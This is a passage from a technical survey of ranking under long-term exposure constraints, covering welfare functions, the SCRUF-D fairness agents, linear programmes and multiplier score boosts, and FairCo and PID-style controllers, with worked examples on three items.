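The weighted sum of exposures can express many goals, as the four examples show, but each item's contribution depends only on that item and its position, so the sum can't express preferences about combinations of items. Suppose an operator has two sports stories, S1 and S2, two politics stories, P1 and P2, and a list with two equally visible positions, and wants every mixed list to score higher than either single-topic list. For S1 and P1 to beat P1 and P2, S1 must have a higher weight than P2. But for S2 and P2 to beat S1 and S2, P2 must have a higher weight than S1, so no set of weights can meet the operator's goal.

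A minimum exposure for each topic solves this problem within one list but not over a month, as in the earlier example of the reader who was shown only sport on Saturday and only politics on Monday. The more flexible general form of the constraint lets an operator define $c$ as 1 for a mixed list and 0 for any other, and require 800 mixed lists in 1,000. This takes more computation, because the system can no longer evaluate items one at a time.

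Equality between groups can be expressed as constraints, but awkwardly. Suppose women make 40% of the requests for which a housing advert is eligible. The operator can require that between 38% and 42% of the advert's exposure go to women, which takes two constraints, one for each bound. The operator has to know the 40% in advance and add two more constraints for every further group, and an advert that nobody sees satisfies all of them. Equal opportunity between groups of items is even more awkward to express, because it divides each group's exposure by its total relevance, which the operator learns only when the period ends.

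Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022), in *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure*, state equality between user groups as a penalty instead. If $v_{j|s}$ is the average exposure of item $j$ to users in group $s$, and $\bar v_j$ is the mean of these over the groups, they subtract

$$\frac{\beta}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sqrt{\eta + \sum_s \left(v_{j|s} - \bar v_j\right)^2}$$

from average user utility, where $m$ is the number of items and $\eta$ is a small constant that keeps the square root smooth. One formula handles any number of groups. But the operator now chooses $\beta$, the weight of the penalty, and has to run the system to find out how large a gap remains.

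Some goals can't be written as long-term ranking constraints because they aren't about rankings. An operator might survey users every few months about their wellbeing or their beliefs about an election, but neither can be computed from one request and one ranking. The operator can only constrain something it believes is connected to them, such as exposure to reliable news, and meeting that constraint doesn't show that the connection is real. Other goals don't fit because they can't be averaged across rankings. Better results next week don't make a search result that reinforces a racist stereotype acceptable, so a rule against such results has to apply to every list.

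### Weighted sums and welfare functions

The main alternatives to the constraint value the next unit of exposure differently. Under the hinge, it is worth $\phi$ until the group reaches its target and nothing afterwards, whereas a weighted sum, the method most operators already use, gives it the same weight even after the target is reached.

A weighted sum has no target, so it doesn't show when an operator's goals can't all be met. *ACT* (2025) combines weights with constraints in video ranking. The operator states guardrails instead of choosing weights, and the method searches for the smallest weights that satisfy them all.

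A concave welfare function lies between the two, since the value of exposure falls gradually as an item gets more of it. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, treat exposure as the utility of an item's producer and maximise

$$(1-\lambda) \sum_{\text{users } i} \psi(u_i, \alpha_1) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{items } j} \psi(v_j, \alpha_2),$$

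where $u_i$ is a user's utility and $v_j$ an item's exposure. The function $\psi(x,\alpha)$ is $x^\alpha$ for positive $\alpha$, $\log x$ for zero and $-x^\alpha$ for negative $\alpha$. With the logarithm, an extra unit is worth $1/x$, so it counts a hundred times as much for an item with 1 unit of exposure as for one with 100. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the ratio is only ten. The operator chooses $\lambda$, the weight of items against users, and the two values of $\alpha$, which set the priority for whoever is worst off on each side.

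Suppose the system maximises average utility plus $\beta$ times the sum of the logarithms of the three items' average exposures. At $\beta = 0.1$, A gets 0.81, B gets 0.45 and C gets 0.24. At $\beta = 0.3$, they get 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38, and as $\beta$ grows all three approach 0.5. An operator that wanted 0.375 for C would have to find $\beta = 0.3$ by trial. The function would also move exposure from A to B, which the operator did not ask for. This lowers average utility to 1.04, compared with 1.075 under a constraint on C alone.

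In return, the operator avoids one kind of wasted utility. Do and colleagues plot people's cumulative utility from worst off to best off, a graph known as a generalised Lorenz curve. They prove that when a ranking maximises their function, no other ranking could raise one side's curve at every point without lowering the other side's. Penalties on inequality don't guarantee this. In reciprocal recommendation, such as dating, where users are also the items, a strong enough penalty can lower every user's utility and, in the limit, make everyone equal at zero.

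Some parameter settings can still greatly reduce total utility. In a test on 13,000 Twitter users, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to −5 more than doubled the total utility of the worst-off tenth, from 120 to 280, but cut the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400. Few operators could predict this tradeoff from the value of $\alpha$ alone. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) offers parameters that are easier to interpret, which are weights on chosen points of the Lorenz curve. An operator could use them to put a weight directly on the total utility of the worst-off tenth.

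When interests conflict, maximizing a welfare function spreads the shortage across people, because an extra unit of utility adds most to welfare when it goes to whoever has least. This requires utilities to be comparable between people. Do and colleagues call this comparability critical, but clicks and likes may not provide it. A welfare function also sets no level that an outsider could check, so an operator can't promise "$\alpha_2 = 0$" the way it can promise "at least half local artists".

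### Fairness agents

The forms so far put every goal into one formula. In *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) instead give each goal its own software agent, called a fairness agent, and combine the agents' rankings using methods from voting theory. Their system, SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), grew out of work with Kiva, a non-profit whose site lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world.

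The operator supplies three functions for each agent. The first scores the fairness of recent lists from 0 (entirely unfair) to 1 (entirely fair), the second rates how open the current user is likely to be to the agent's items, and the third scores the items. When a user arrives, an allocation rule decides which agents take part. For instance, it may pick the agent with the lowest fairness score, or draw at random with better odds for agents that have low fairness scores and suit the user. A choice rule then combines the selected agents' item scores with the recommender's own list.

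In one of the paper's examples, the recommender scores a clothing loan at 0.6 and a health loan at 0.3. The allocation rule picks the health agent, which scores every health loan at 1 and every other loan at 0. With weights of 0.75 for the recommender and 0.25 for the agent, the health loan gets 0.475 and moves ahead of the clothing loan at 0.45. For the next user, the health agent's goal is met, and the rule picks an agent for African loans. By the third user, all the agents' goals are met, and the user receives the recommender's list unchanged.

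SCRUF-D is attractive because the goals needn't share a definition of fairness. One agent can track a share of all recommendations while another checks that every list contains at least one African loan, and Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) later ran agents with different definitions side by side. SCRUF-D assumes that the agents' scores are comparable, so that 0.5 from one is as bad as 0.5 from another. Aird's team considers this a weaker assumption than comparing fairness with utility, as a violation cost does. That is true of the allocation step, but setting the weight on the recommender's own list still requires comparing fairness with utility.

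SCRUF-D's agents take turns when their goals can't all be met, but this doesn't guarantee progress. On a film dataset, Aird and colleagues set targets of 28% for non-English films and 12% for films with women as writers or directors. Under every combination of rules they tried, the non-English films ended above their target, by up to 26%, while the women's films reached at most 40% of theirs, up from 11% with no intervention. A competing method, Multi-FR, exceeded both targets but lost more than three quarters of the ranking accuracy. With the constraint form, an operator could raise $\phi$ for the women's films alone and see what the operator would have to give up to provide the missing exposure. SCRUF-D has one weight for the recommender against all the agents together, and no separate weight for each goal.

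The voting methods added little, since simply adding a bonus to the scores of an agent's items often did as well as the more elaborate rules. When the bonus grows with the agent's shortfall, this method is close to how a controller enforces a constraint. Aird and colleagues also worry about "bossy" users, whose narrow tastes keep the agents from influencing their lists, so that all the sacrifices for fairness fall on more tolerant users. The constraint form has a similar tendency, because it favors swaps in the lists of people who mind them least.

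SCRUF-D also takes more work to set up than a target and a price. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left it out of a comparison of methods because the researchers would have had to design and calibrate the agents and the voting separately for each of four datasets. At Kiva, that work included interviews with the people affected, which would help with any of these forms. Even so, domain experts select the agents in SCRUF-D, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out. The paper suggests that each agent could represent a group of stakeholders instead of a definition of fairness.

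## Computing one ranking under a constraint

The simplest case has one request and one floor. Suppose C must receive an exposure of at least 0.3 whenever A, B and C compete. In a fixed ranking C gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so any fixed ranking that meets the floor gives C at least 0.5. The best of these puts C second, for a utility of 1.05, compared with 1.15 without the floor. Singh and Joachims found a way to give C exactly 0.3 without searching through every possible order (fifty items have about $3 \times 10^{64}$ of them).

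### A table of probabilities

The method chooses the probability $P_{jk}$ that item $j$ lands in position $k$, then draws a ranking at random according to these probabilities. The probabilities form a square table called a doubly stochastic matrix. Each row adds up to 1 because every item gets one position, and each column adds up to 1 because every position holds one item. An ordinary ranking is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1.

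An item's expected exposure is the sum of its probabilities, each multiplied by the weight of the position. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the same probabilities. Finding the best table is therefore a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j \sum_k r_j P_{jk} v_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k P_{jk} = 1, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = 1, \quad P_{jk} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k P_{Ck}\, e_k \ge 0.3.$$

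Only the last condition concerns the operator's goal. Singh and Joachims write such conditions in the form $f^{\top} P g = h$, where $f$ holds a number for each item and $g$ a number for each position. To give groups $G_0$ and $G_1$ equal average exposure, $f$ is $1/|G_0|$ for each item in $G_0$ and $-1/|G_1|$ for each item in $G_1$, and $h$ is zero. An operator can add several such conditions to one programme.

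For A, B and C, the best table is:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

C's expected exposure is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the expected utility is

$$0.8 + 0.5 \times (0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 1.09.$$

The floor costs 0.06 of utility this way, against 0.10 for the fixed ranking.

### From the table to a list

Users need a list, so the system uses the Birkhoff-von Neumann decomposition to turn the table into a probability distribution over rankings. The decomposition finds a ranking that uses only non-zero entries, gives it a probability equal to the smallest entry it uses, subtracts that probability from every entry the ranking uses, and repeats with what remains. In the example, the ranking A, C, B uses entries of 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so it gets probability 0.6. Subtracting leaves three entries of 0.4, which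 give the ranking A, B, C. The system therefore shows A, C, B in 60% of cases and A, B, C in 40%. A table for $n$ items never needs more than $(n-1)^2+1$ rankings.

In Singh and Joachims's example of six job applicants, the solution that gave men and women equal average exposure was also a lottery between two rankings. It lowered utility by only 0.4%, because the applicants were almost equally relevant.

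The table doesn't record which items appear together. In the earlier example, S1 and S2 are sports stories and P1 and P2 are politics stories. Suppose one lottery chooses with equal probability between lists that begin S1, S2 and lists that begin P1, P2. Another chooses with equal probability between lists that begin S1, P2 and lists that begin P1, S2. The two lotteries can have the same table, even though the first never puts one sports story and one politics story in the top two positions and the second always does. So the linear programme can't enforce a rule about which items appear together.

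The floor also holds only on average. Over 1,000 independent draws, C's expected exposure is 300, but the total falls below that in nearly half of such runs, typically by a few units. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a user who repeats a request sees the same list. That makes the service less confusing, but 40% of users then never see C.

*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) replaces the random draws with a schedule. It compares this to placing a coin on alternate sides, which always gives five heads in ten placements, whereas ten tosses give exactly five only about a quarter of the time. For C, a schedule could show the ranking A, C, B on the first, third and fifth of every five requests, which gives C exactly 0.3. This assumes that the same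 request recurs with the same candidates, which suits a popular search query better than a personal feed.

### The multiplier as a score boost

The linear programme has a second solution hidden in it, and for a live system it is the more useful one. Put a price $\lambda$ on C's exposure and move the floor into the objective. If $E_j$ is the expected exposure of item $j$, the system now maximises

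$$\sum_j r_j E_j + \lambda\,(E_C - 0.3).$$

Each unit of C's exposure counts as $0.5 + \lambda$, as if $\lambda$ had been added to C's relevance. For any given $\lambda$, sorting by these adjusted scores is optimal. As with a boost set by hand, a value just below 0.2 gives C no exposure and one just above it gives C 0.5. B and C tie, at 0.7, only when $\lambda$ is exactly 0.2, the gap in their relevance. Either order is then optimal, and so is any mixture of the two, including the one that gives C 0.3. The $\lambda$ that goes with the optimal table, called the constraint's multiplier, must therefore be 0.2.

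So the constraint acts as a score boost, which operators already adjust by hand, except that the floor determines its size. If retraining lowered B's relevance to 0.62, as in the earlier example, the multiplier would fall to 0.12 and C would keep its 0.3. The multiplier is also the rate at which utility falls as the floor rises. Before retraining, raising the floor from 0.3 to 0.31 would reduce utility by another 0.002.

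With several constraints, each item's boost is the sum of the multipliers of the constraints it helps to meet, each scaled by how much the item helps. Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022) prove in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* that sorting by the boosted scores is enough, provided that utility and all the constraints use the same position weights. This follows from applying the swap argument behind the Probability Ranking Principle to the boosted scores. If the weights differ, an item's best position no longer depends on a single score, so the system has to match items to positions. The general algorithm for this takes time that grows with the cube of the number of items.

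However, when B and C tie, sorting doesn't show that they should trade places in a 60:40 ratio, and an unlucky tie-break leaves C with nothing. Tkachenko and colleagues scale the multipliers up slightly so that ties go to the item the constraint favours. In the example, this always produces A, C, B, the fixed ranking with a utility of 1.05. A system that only sorts therefore loses the benefit of the lottery, but this usually matters less on a long list, where one swap is a small part of the total.

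### Finding the multiplier in time

A live system has little time for these computations. Tkachenko and colleagues allow 50 milliseconds, because people notice delays above 100 milliseconds and the network takes up part of that time. But a table for 500 items has 250,000 entries. Kletti and colleagues estimate that the time to solve the linear programme grows with the fifth power of the number of items, so doubling the number of items makes it take about 32 times as long. The decomposition was even slower, taking about 70 seconds for 100 items on a laptop.

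The method avoids the table by working with the exposures directly, which takes one number per item. A set of exposures is achievable if it has the same total as the position weights and, for every $k$, the $k$ smallest exposures add up to at least as much as the $k$ smallest position weights. The exposures in the example, 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, pass because 0.2 is more than 0, and 0.2 plus 0.3 equals 0 plus 0.5. The method then needs a lottery over at most $n$ rankings. On a public web-search dataset it took about half a second per query, compared with 31 seconds for the linear programme and its decomposition. However, it requires a target for every item, and an operator may only want to set a minimum exposure for a group.

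*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) still uses the table but computes it approximately. The method starts from a table of positive numbers, with larger numbers for better placements, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each row and each column adds up to roughly 1. Graphics processors can do this rescaling quickly.

Searching for the multiplier directly, without the table, is faster. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (Lu, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) does this by repeatedly halving the range of possible multipliers. The algorithm tries a multiplier, sorts the items, and checks whether the resulting list meets the floor. If it does, the algorithm tries a lower multiplier, and if not, a higher one. For C, the guesses would approach 0.2, and the algorithm would return the list for a value just above it. With 500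 items and 50 positions, this took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.2 to 0.36 for a leading commercial solver, and the result was within 0.05% of the best possible fixed ranking. But halving works only for a single constraint, and with five the algorithm would have to search for five multipliers at once.

In *Fast and Ethical*, Tkachenko and colleagues (2024) predict the multipliers. They solve the full problem in advance for a sample of users, then estimate a new user's multipliers from those of the ten most similar users in the sample. In a test on film ratings, they computed exact multipliers for 750 users and predicted them for another 250, under five constraints such as minimum shares of exposure for science fiction and for films about racial issues. The system ranked 1,000 films in under 50 milliseconds and met the constraints almost as often as the exact method, which can take minutes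 or longer on problems of realistic size. Giving every user the sample's average multipliers worked less well on the films. It did about as well as personal predictions on news articles, but that test had only six users.

The weak point is that the predictions in these tests used only information about the user, while C's multiplier depends on the gap between B and C and so changes whenever the candidates change. Ignoring the candidates is reasonable for a stable catalogue of films, but a news site would have to solve a fresh sample very often.

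Recommenders that generate a list item by item have no complete set of scores to sort. For these recommenders, *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) updates the multiplier after each item based on how far the list still is from its target.

### PermR, and revenue as the goal

Avito, a Russian classified ads site, gave up on multipliers. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to increase revenue from search results without making them worse in other respects. It set seven floors for every query: two for relevance, one for relevance in the top five, and four for measures of quality such as the risk of fraud. Each floor equals what the existing ranking achieves, so at least that ranking always meets all seven. The best solver took 0.6 seconds on average to find the optimal fixed ranking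 of 50 items, but Avito allows only 0.05 seconds.

The company's algorithm, PermR, starts from the existing ranking and swaps adjacent items. While all seven floors hold, it swaps pairs in which the lower item would earn more, favouring large differences. When a swap breaks a floor, PermR tries to repair it with the next swaps. After 750 steps, it returns the most profitable ranking it has found that meets every floor. If it has found no improvement, the user gets the original list.

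On 27,000 logged queries, PermR raised expected revenue by 2.6%, about 63% of the exact method's 4.1% gain. In a 14-day online test covering 56 million queries, actual revenue rose by 2.0% (±0.4). Shirokovskikh and colleagues state that the floors were met but give online results only for revenue. The floors apply to predicted relevance, so how well they protect users depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

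Singh and Joachims maximised usefulness to the user, with constraints to protect the items. Avito used the same mathematics to maximise its own revenue, with constraints to protect the user. Lu and colleagues also maximised revenue, from sponsored listings at an unnamed online marketplace, and required each list to keep 90% or 95% of the highest possible relevance. In a 19-day test with 329 million visits, the 90% floor raised revenue per customer by 1.8% over a carefully tuned ranking formula. The 95% floor raised purchases by 3.2%, but its 0.8% gain in revenue could have been due to chance. The marketplace has used the method since January 2023. Whether a constraint serves the public depends on the goals of whoever sets it, and the large field tests have been of commercial uses.

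Some rules are so restrictive that a system can try every list that obeys them. At the Chinese video site Bilibili, a page may hold at most two adverts, with a minimum distance between them. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the combinations these rules permit and scores them with a neural network. A minimum exposure for a group usually rules out far fewer lists, leaving too many to try.

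### Every list, or only the total

All of these methods apply the constraint to each list separately, which is stricter than a long-term goal requires. If C gets 0.3 in every list, it gets 300 over 1,000 lists, but there are many other ways to reach 300, and some of them give users better rankings overall.

Suppose half of 1,000 requests come from the users described so far, who rate C at 0.5. The other half come from users who rate C at 0.65 but rate A and B as the first group does. Without a constraint, the total utility is 1,150.

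| Constraint on C | C's total exposure | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.3 in every list, fixed rankings | 500 | 1,087.5 |
| At least 0.3 expected in every list, lotteries | 300 | 1,112.5 |
| At least 300 in total | 300 | 1,130 |

In the last row, C never appears above third place for users who rate it at 0.5. For the other users, it comes second in 400 lists and first in 100. The loss is 20 units of utility, about half the loss with lotteries and a third of the loss with fixed rankings. This method also doesn't need a lottery, because the total can reach 300 with whole lists.

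A floor on every list wastes engagement. It has a separate multiplier for each type of request, 0.2 for the first type of user and 0.05 for the second, so the system gives up four times as much engagement for the same exposure in half of its lists as in the other half. This is why De Pasquale and colleagues warn that enforcing fairness at every step may greatly reduce short-term engagement. A constraint on the total has a single multiplier, here 0.15. With that multiplier, C still scores below B for the first type of user and ties with A for the second. A floor on every list can also be impossible to meet, for instance when retrieval finds no candidates from the group, whereas a constraint on the total lets the system provide the exposure on a later, more suitable request.

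The marketplace test doesn't show that a floor on each list works better than a floor on the total, because it didn't compare the two. A floor on every list beat an old formula that used one fixed weight for all visits, but that formula weighed commission against advertising fees and had no separate term for relevance.

Letting requests compensate for one another means a total can be met with less sacrifice, but the best ranking for one request then depends on all the others, which makes it harder to compute. Lu and colleagues tried solving a whole day at once, with stock limits and revenue targets for 5,408 sellers. The linear programme had 266 million variables and took more than seven hours, so they could only solve it for a day that was already over. They propose keeping the multipliers from that solution and adding them to the next day's scores, though their field tests didn't include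 this step. *Online Ranking with Constraints* (2017) had proposed much the same, with multipliers learned from a sample of earlier sessions. Stored multipliers give the right total only if the new requests resemble the old ones; otherwise, the system has to correct them as requests come in.

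## Controllers that meet a target over many rankings

Multipliers stored from yesterday go wrong when today's requests are different, but the error shows up in the running total while there is still time to correct it. If C's group should have had 90 units of exposure by now but has had only 70, the system can raise the group's multiplier. An algorithm that compares progress with the target and adjusts the next ranking is called a controller, an engineering term. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with the setting and adjusts the heating without needing a weather forecast.

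### FairCo and the proportional boost

The first controller for long-term fairness in rankings was FairCo, which Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*. Its goal is equal opportunity, so exposure should be proportional to relevance. FairCo measures how far an item trails the best-served item in exposure per unit of relevance, and adds a multiple of this gap to the item's score. If every item counts as its own group, the score of item $j$ for request $t$ is

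$$r_{t,j} + \gamma\,(t-1)\,\max_{i}\left(\frac{\bar v_i}{\bar q_i} - \frac{\bar v_j}{\bar q_j}\right),$$

where $\bar v$ is an item's average exposure over the earlier requests and $\bar q$ its average relevance. The gain $\gamma$ sets how strongly the system reacts. The best-served item has a gap of zero and gets no boost. The system then sorts by the new scores, so a request takes hardly more computation than before.

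The factor $t-1$ turns a gap between averages into a gap between totals. An average gap of 0.01 amounts to 1 unit after 100 rankings and 100 units after 10,000, and the boost grows with it. Morik and colleagues prove that the average gap shrinks towards zero, since it is at most one over the gain, plus a constant, all divided by the number of rankings. The total gap therefore stays below a fixed limit, but it need not shrink.

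Tests of FairCo used simulated news readers and film ratings from the public MovieLens dataset. FairCo had to learn relevance from clicks while already controlling exposure. A method that solved a linear programme did no better than FairCo.

Usunier and colleagues object to FairCo's growing weight on fairness. FairCo keeps reducing the disparity for as long as it runs, and its proof doesn't cover how much utility users lose. An operator also can't set it to stop at a partial reduction. The team's own algorithm, OFFR, gives fairness a fixed weight and adjusts scores according to average exposure. They compared the two on listening data from the music site Last.fm, using 15,000 users and 15,000 artists. OFFR soon reached its final level of fairness, but users lost a lot of utility at first and less over time. FairCo with a small gain started with high user utility, which fell gradually as fairness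 improved. As Usunier's team says, neither pattern is better in general, since the choice depends on whether users or artists should be worse off early on.

OFFR's weight, like any other, doesn't set a level of exposure. Brantley and colleagues keep the target and use the violation cost $\phi$ to limit the sacrifice made to meet it.

### Charging the full penalty at every request

Brantley and colleagues' objective is total utility minus $\phi$ times the final shortfall. The system can't calculate this until after the last request, so it has to maximise a substitute in the meantime. They derive three controllers, each with a different substitute. Let $s_t$ be the progress made in the first $t$ requests.

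The myopic controller treats every request as the last and scales the target down to match. After a quarter of the requests, it expects a quarter of the target. It chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; u(a \mid x_t) - \phi\left(\frac{t}{T}\,\tau - s_{t-1} - c(a \mid x_t)\right)_{+}.$$

This applies the full violation penalty for being behind schedule now, although the operator only cares about the shortfall at the end. The error does more harm as $\phi$ rises. For example, suppose there are 20 requests with a target of 0.3 per request, or 6.0 in total, and the users alternate between the two types from the previous section. The first type rates C at 0.5 and the second rates it at 0.65. Someone who knew all 20 requests in advance could reach 6.0 by serving C only to the second type, with a loss of 0.4 in utility.

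Restricted to fixed rankings, the myopic controller also reaches 6.0, but it loses 0.45 when $\phi$ is 0.4 and 0.75 when $\phi$ is 4. At the seventh request, for example, C is 0.1 behind schedule and the user rates it at 0.5, so moving C up to second place loses 0.1. At $\phi = 0.4$ the penalty for waiting is only 0.04, so the controller waits, and the same move loses only 0.025 with the next user. At $\phi = 4$ the penalty for waiting is 0.4, so the controller moves C up at once. Raising $\phi$, which an operator would do to give the final total more weight, therefore also makes this controller follow the schedule more strictly.

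### Updating the multiplier instead

The stationary controller avoids the timetable by learning a price. Its derivation starts by rewriting the penalty:

$$-\phi\left(\tau - \sum_t c_t\right)_{+} = \min_{0 \le \lambda \le \phi} \; -\lambda\left(\tau - \sum_t c_t\right),$$

where $c_t$ is the progress from request $t$. If the total falls short, the minimum is at $\lambda = \phi$ and equals the full penalty. If the total exceeds the target, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and there is no penalty.

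For any fixed $\lambda$, the right-hand side is a plain sum over requests. The future drops out, and the best ranking for the current request is

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; u(a \mid x_t) + \lambda_{t-1}\, c(a \mid x_t).$$

The controller doesn't know the right $\lambda$, so it corrects its guess after each ranking by a gradient step, a small move in the direction that lowers the expression being minimised:

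$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma\left(\frac{\tau}{T} - c_t\right).$$

If C got less than its 0.3 from this request, its price goes up; if it got more, the price goes down. Starting from $\lambda_0 = 0$ and adding up all the steps gives

$$\lambda_t = \gamma\left(\frac{t}{T}\,\tau - s_t\right).$$

So the multiplier is always the gain times the gap between scheduled and actual progress. When utility and exposure use the same position weights, maximising is just sorting, and the system ranks items by

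$$r_{t,j} + W_{t,j}\left[\gamma\left(\frac{t-1}{T}\,\tau - s_{t-1}\right)\right]_{[0,\phi]}.$$

The subscript means that the system replaces a negative value by 0 and a value above $\phi$ by $\phi$. (The printed listing of this algorithm has a minus sign in front of the multiplier, which would push a lagging group further down. The plus sign in the derivation is correct.)

Like FairCo, the stationary controller applies a boost proportional to the gap, which engineers call proportional control. FairCo measures the gap against the best-served group, whereas the stationary controller measures it against a schedule and caps the boost at $\phi$ per unit. Morik's team proposed the boost as a heuristic, and the derivation shows what it optimises.

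The equivalence has conditions. The steps must have a fixed size, and the two sets of position weights must match.

The controller stores the unclipped multiplier and clips it only when computing scores. If C gets ahead of schedule, the stored multiplier goes negative, and C gets no further boost until its surplus is gone.

### C over twenty requests

Suppose all 20 users rate A, B and C at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the gain is 0.42, and $\phi$ is high enough not to matter. C moves into second place when its boost exceeds 0.2 and into first when it exceeds 0.3.

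| Request | Scheduled so far | C's exposure so far | Gap | Boost | C's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | third |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.126 | third |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.252 | second |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.168 | third |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.294 | second |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.210 | second |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.126 | third |

Request 7 has the same gap as request 2, so the pattern of requests 2 to 6 repeats, with C in second place three times out of five. This matches the linear programme's 60:40 mixture, but the controller needs neither a lottery nor a linear programme. By the end, C has been second 11 times and has an exposure of 5.5 against a target of 6.0. Users have lost 1.1 of utility out of 23.0.

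The missing 0.5 results from proportional control. C needs a boost of about 0.2 to compete with B, and the controller boosts C only in proportion to the gap, so the gap has to stay around $0.2 / 0.42$, or 0.48. If it closed, the boost would vanish and C would fall back to third. In general, the gap settles near the multiplier the constraint needs, divided by the gain.

The shortfall doesn't grow with time, which fits the form of Morik's bound. Over 1,000 requests the same controller would deliver 299.5 out of 300, a difference no operator would notice, but over 20 requests it misses the target by 8%. The shortfall therefore matters most for goals with small totals, such as a handful of push messages or a new artist's first week.

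### Closing the gap

Changing the gain, the cap or the starting value gives different results on the same 20 requests:

| Controller | C's exposure | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Gain 0.42 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Gain 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Gain 4.2, $\phi = 0.25$ | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Gain 0.42, multiplier starts at 0.21 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Gain 0.42 plus integral term of 0.05 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

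Fixed rankings that reach the target of 6.0 lose at least 1.2. A gain of 4.2 reaches the target but overreacts. A gap of 0.3 now produces a boost of 1.26, which moves C above both A and B, and then C gets nothing for the next two or three requests. Users lose more per unit of exposure when C is first than when it is second, so they lose 1.5. Setting $\phi$ to 0.25 prevents this, because the controller is no longer allowed to accept the loss from putting C first.

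Starting the multiplier at 0.21 also removes the shortfall, because the boost no longer has to come entirely from the gap. Yesterday's stored multiplier gives the controller a good first guess, and feedback from the gap corrects it.

An integral term achieves the same result without a good guess. It adds a multiple of the sum of all past gaps to the boost. As long as C is behind, the sum keeps growing, so a constant shortfall can't last. Once this term supplies the necessary 0.2 by itself, the gap can fall to zero. *SPPID* (2026), a general analysis of multiplier updates, likewise describes the integral term as driving accumulated violations to zero.

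Whether a controller counts as "integral" depends on what it measures. *Analysis of Dual-Based PID Controllers through Convolutional Mirror Descent* (Balseiro, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies controllers for advertising budgets and similar problems. (PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative; the derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing.) In that paper, the error is the gap for a single request, here $0.3 - c_t$, and the multiplier changes in proportion to it. Adding up those changes gives the stationary controller, so the same rule is proportional control of C's total and integral control of C's rate. This is why, in the run above, C gets the right amount per request in the long run while its total stays half a unit behind.

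*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) likewise describes the traditional multiplier update as a running sum of constraint errors. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) adds a term proportional to a smoothed version of the latest errors. In a recommender, this would make the boost respond to errors in the last few rankings as well as to the total error.

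A sum of past gaps has a drawback, which is that it goes on boosting C after C has caught up. C then overshoots, the gaps turn negative, and the sum takes a while to unwind. Balseiro and colleagues warn that simply adding up all past errors can make the multiplier oscillate without settling, and they use an average that gradually forgets old errors. In their notation the proportional gain is $K_P$, the integral gain is $K_I$, and each error counts $\beta$ times as much after every further request. For C, the final shortfall would then be roughly

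$$\frac{0.2}{K_P + K_I/(1-\beta)}.$$

Forgetting therefore reduces the shortfall, much as a higher gain would, but doesn't eliminate it. Combining proportional and integral terms worked best in the numerical tests, though the strongest guarantee is for a controller that uses only the proportional term.

The controllers above add a correction to each multiplier, but a controller can instead multiply it by a factor. According to Balseiro's team, practitioners often prefer multiplicative updates because additive ones are too sensitive to their settings. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* uses multiplicative updates within a single list, comparing each item's contribution with an equal share of the list's target. A multiplier updated this way can't turn negative, but it must start above zero because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

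### When the order of requests matters

A schedule that rises in a straight line suits a steady stream of similar requests, but demand on real platforms follows recurring patterns. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of a news site that attracts more sports readers at weekends, when sports stories can gain exposure with almost no loss of relevance.

With the alternating users, the stationary controller at a gain of 0.42 delivers the full 6.0 and loses 0.5, whether $\phi$ is 0.4 or 4. If the ten users who rate C at 0.5 instead come first and the ten who rate it at 0.65 come last, the best loss in hindsight is still 0.4, because the requests are the same. But the stationary controller now loses 0.825. It boosts C when C falls behind in the first half, at a loss of 0.5, although waiting would have led to a much smaller loss.

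The predictive controller replaces the straight line with forecasts. It splits the final total into the progress already made, the contribution of the current ranking, and the progress still to come. The last part is unknown, so the controller uses $B$ forecasts of it, $\hat C_t^1$ to $\hat C_t^B$, each with its own multiplier. It chooses the ranking

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; u(a \mid x_t) + \bar\lambda_{t-1}\, c(a \mid x_t),$$

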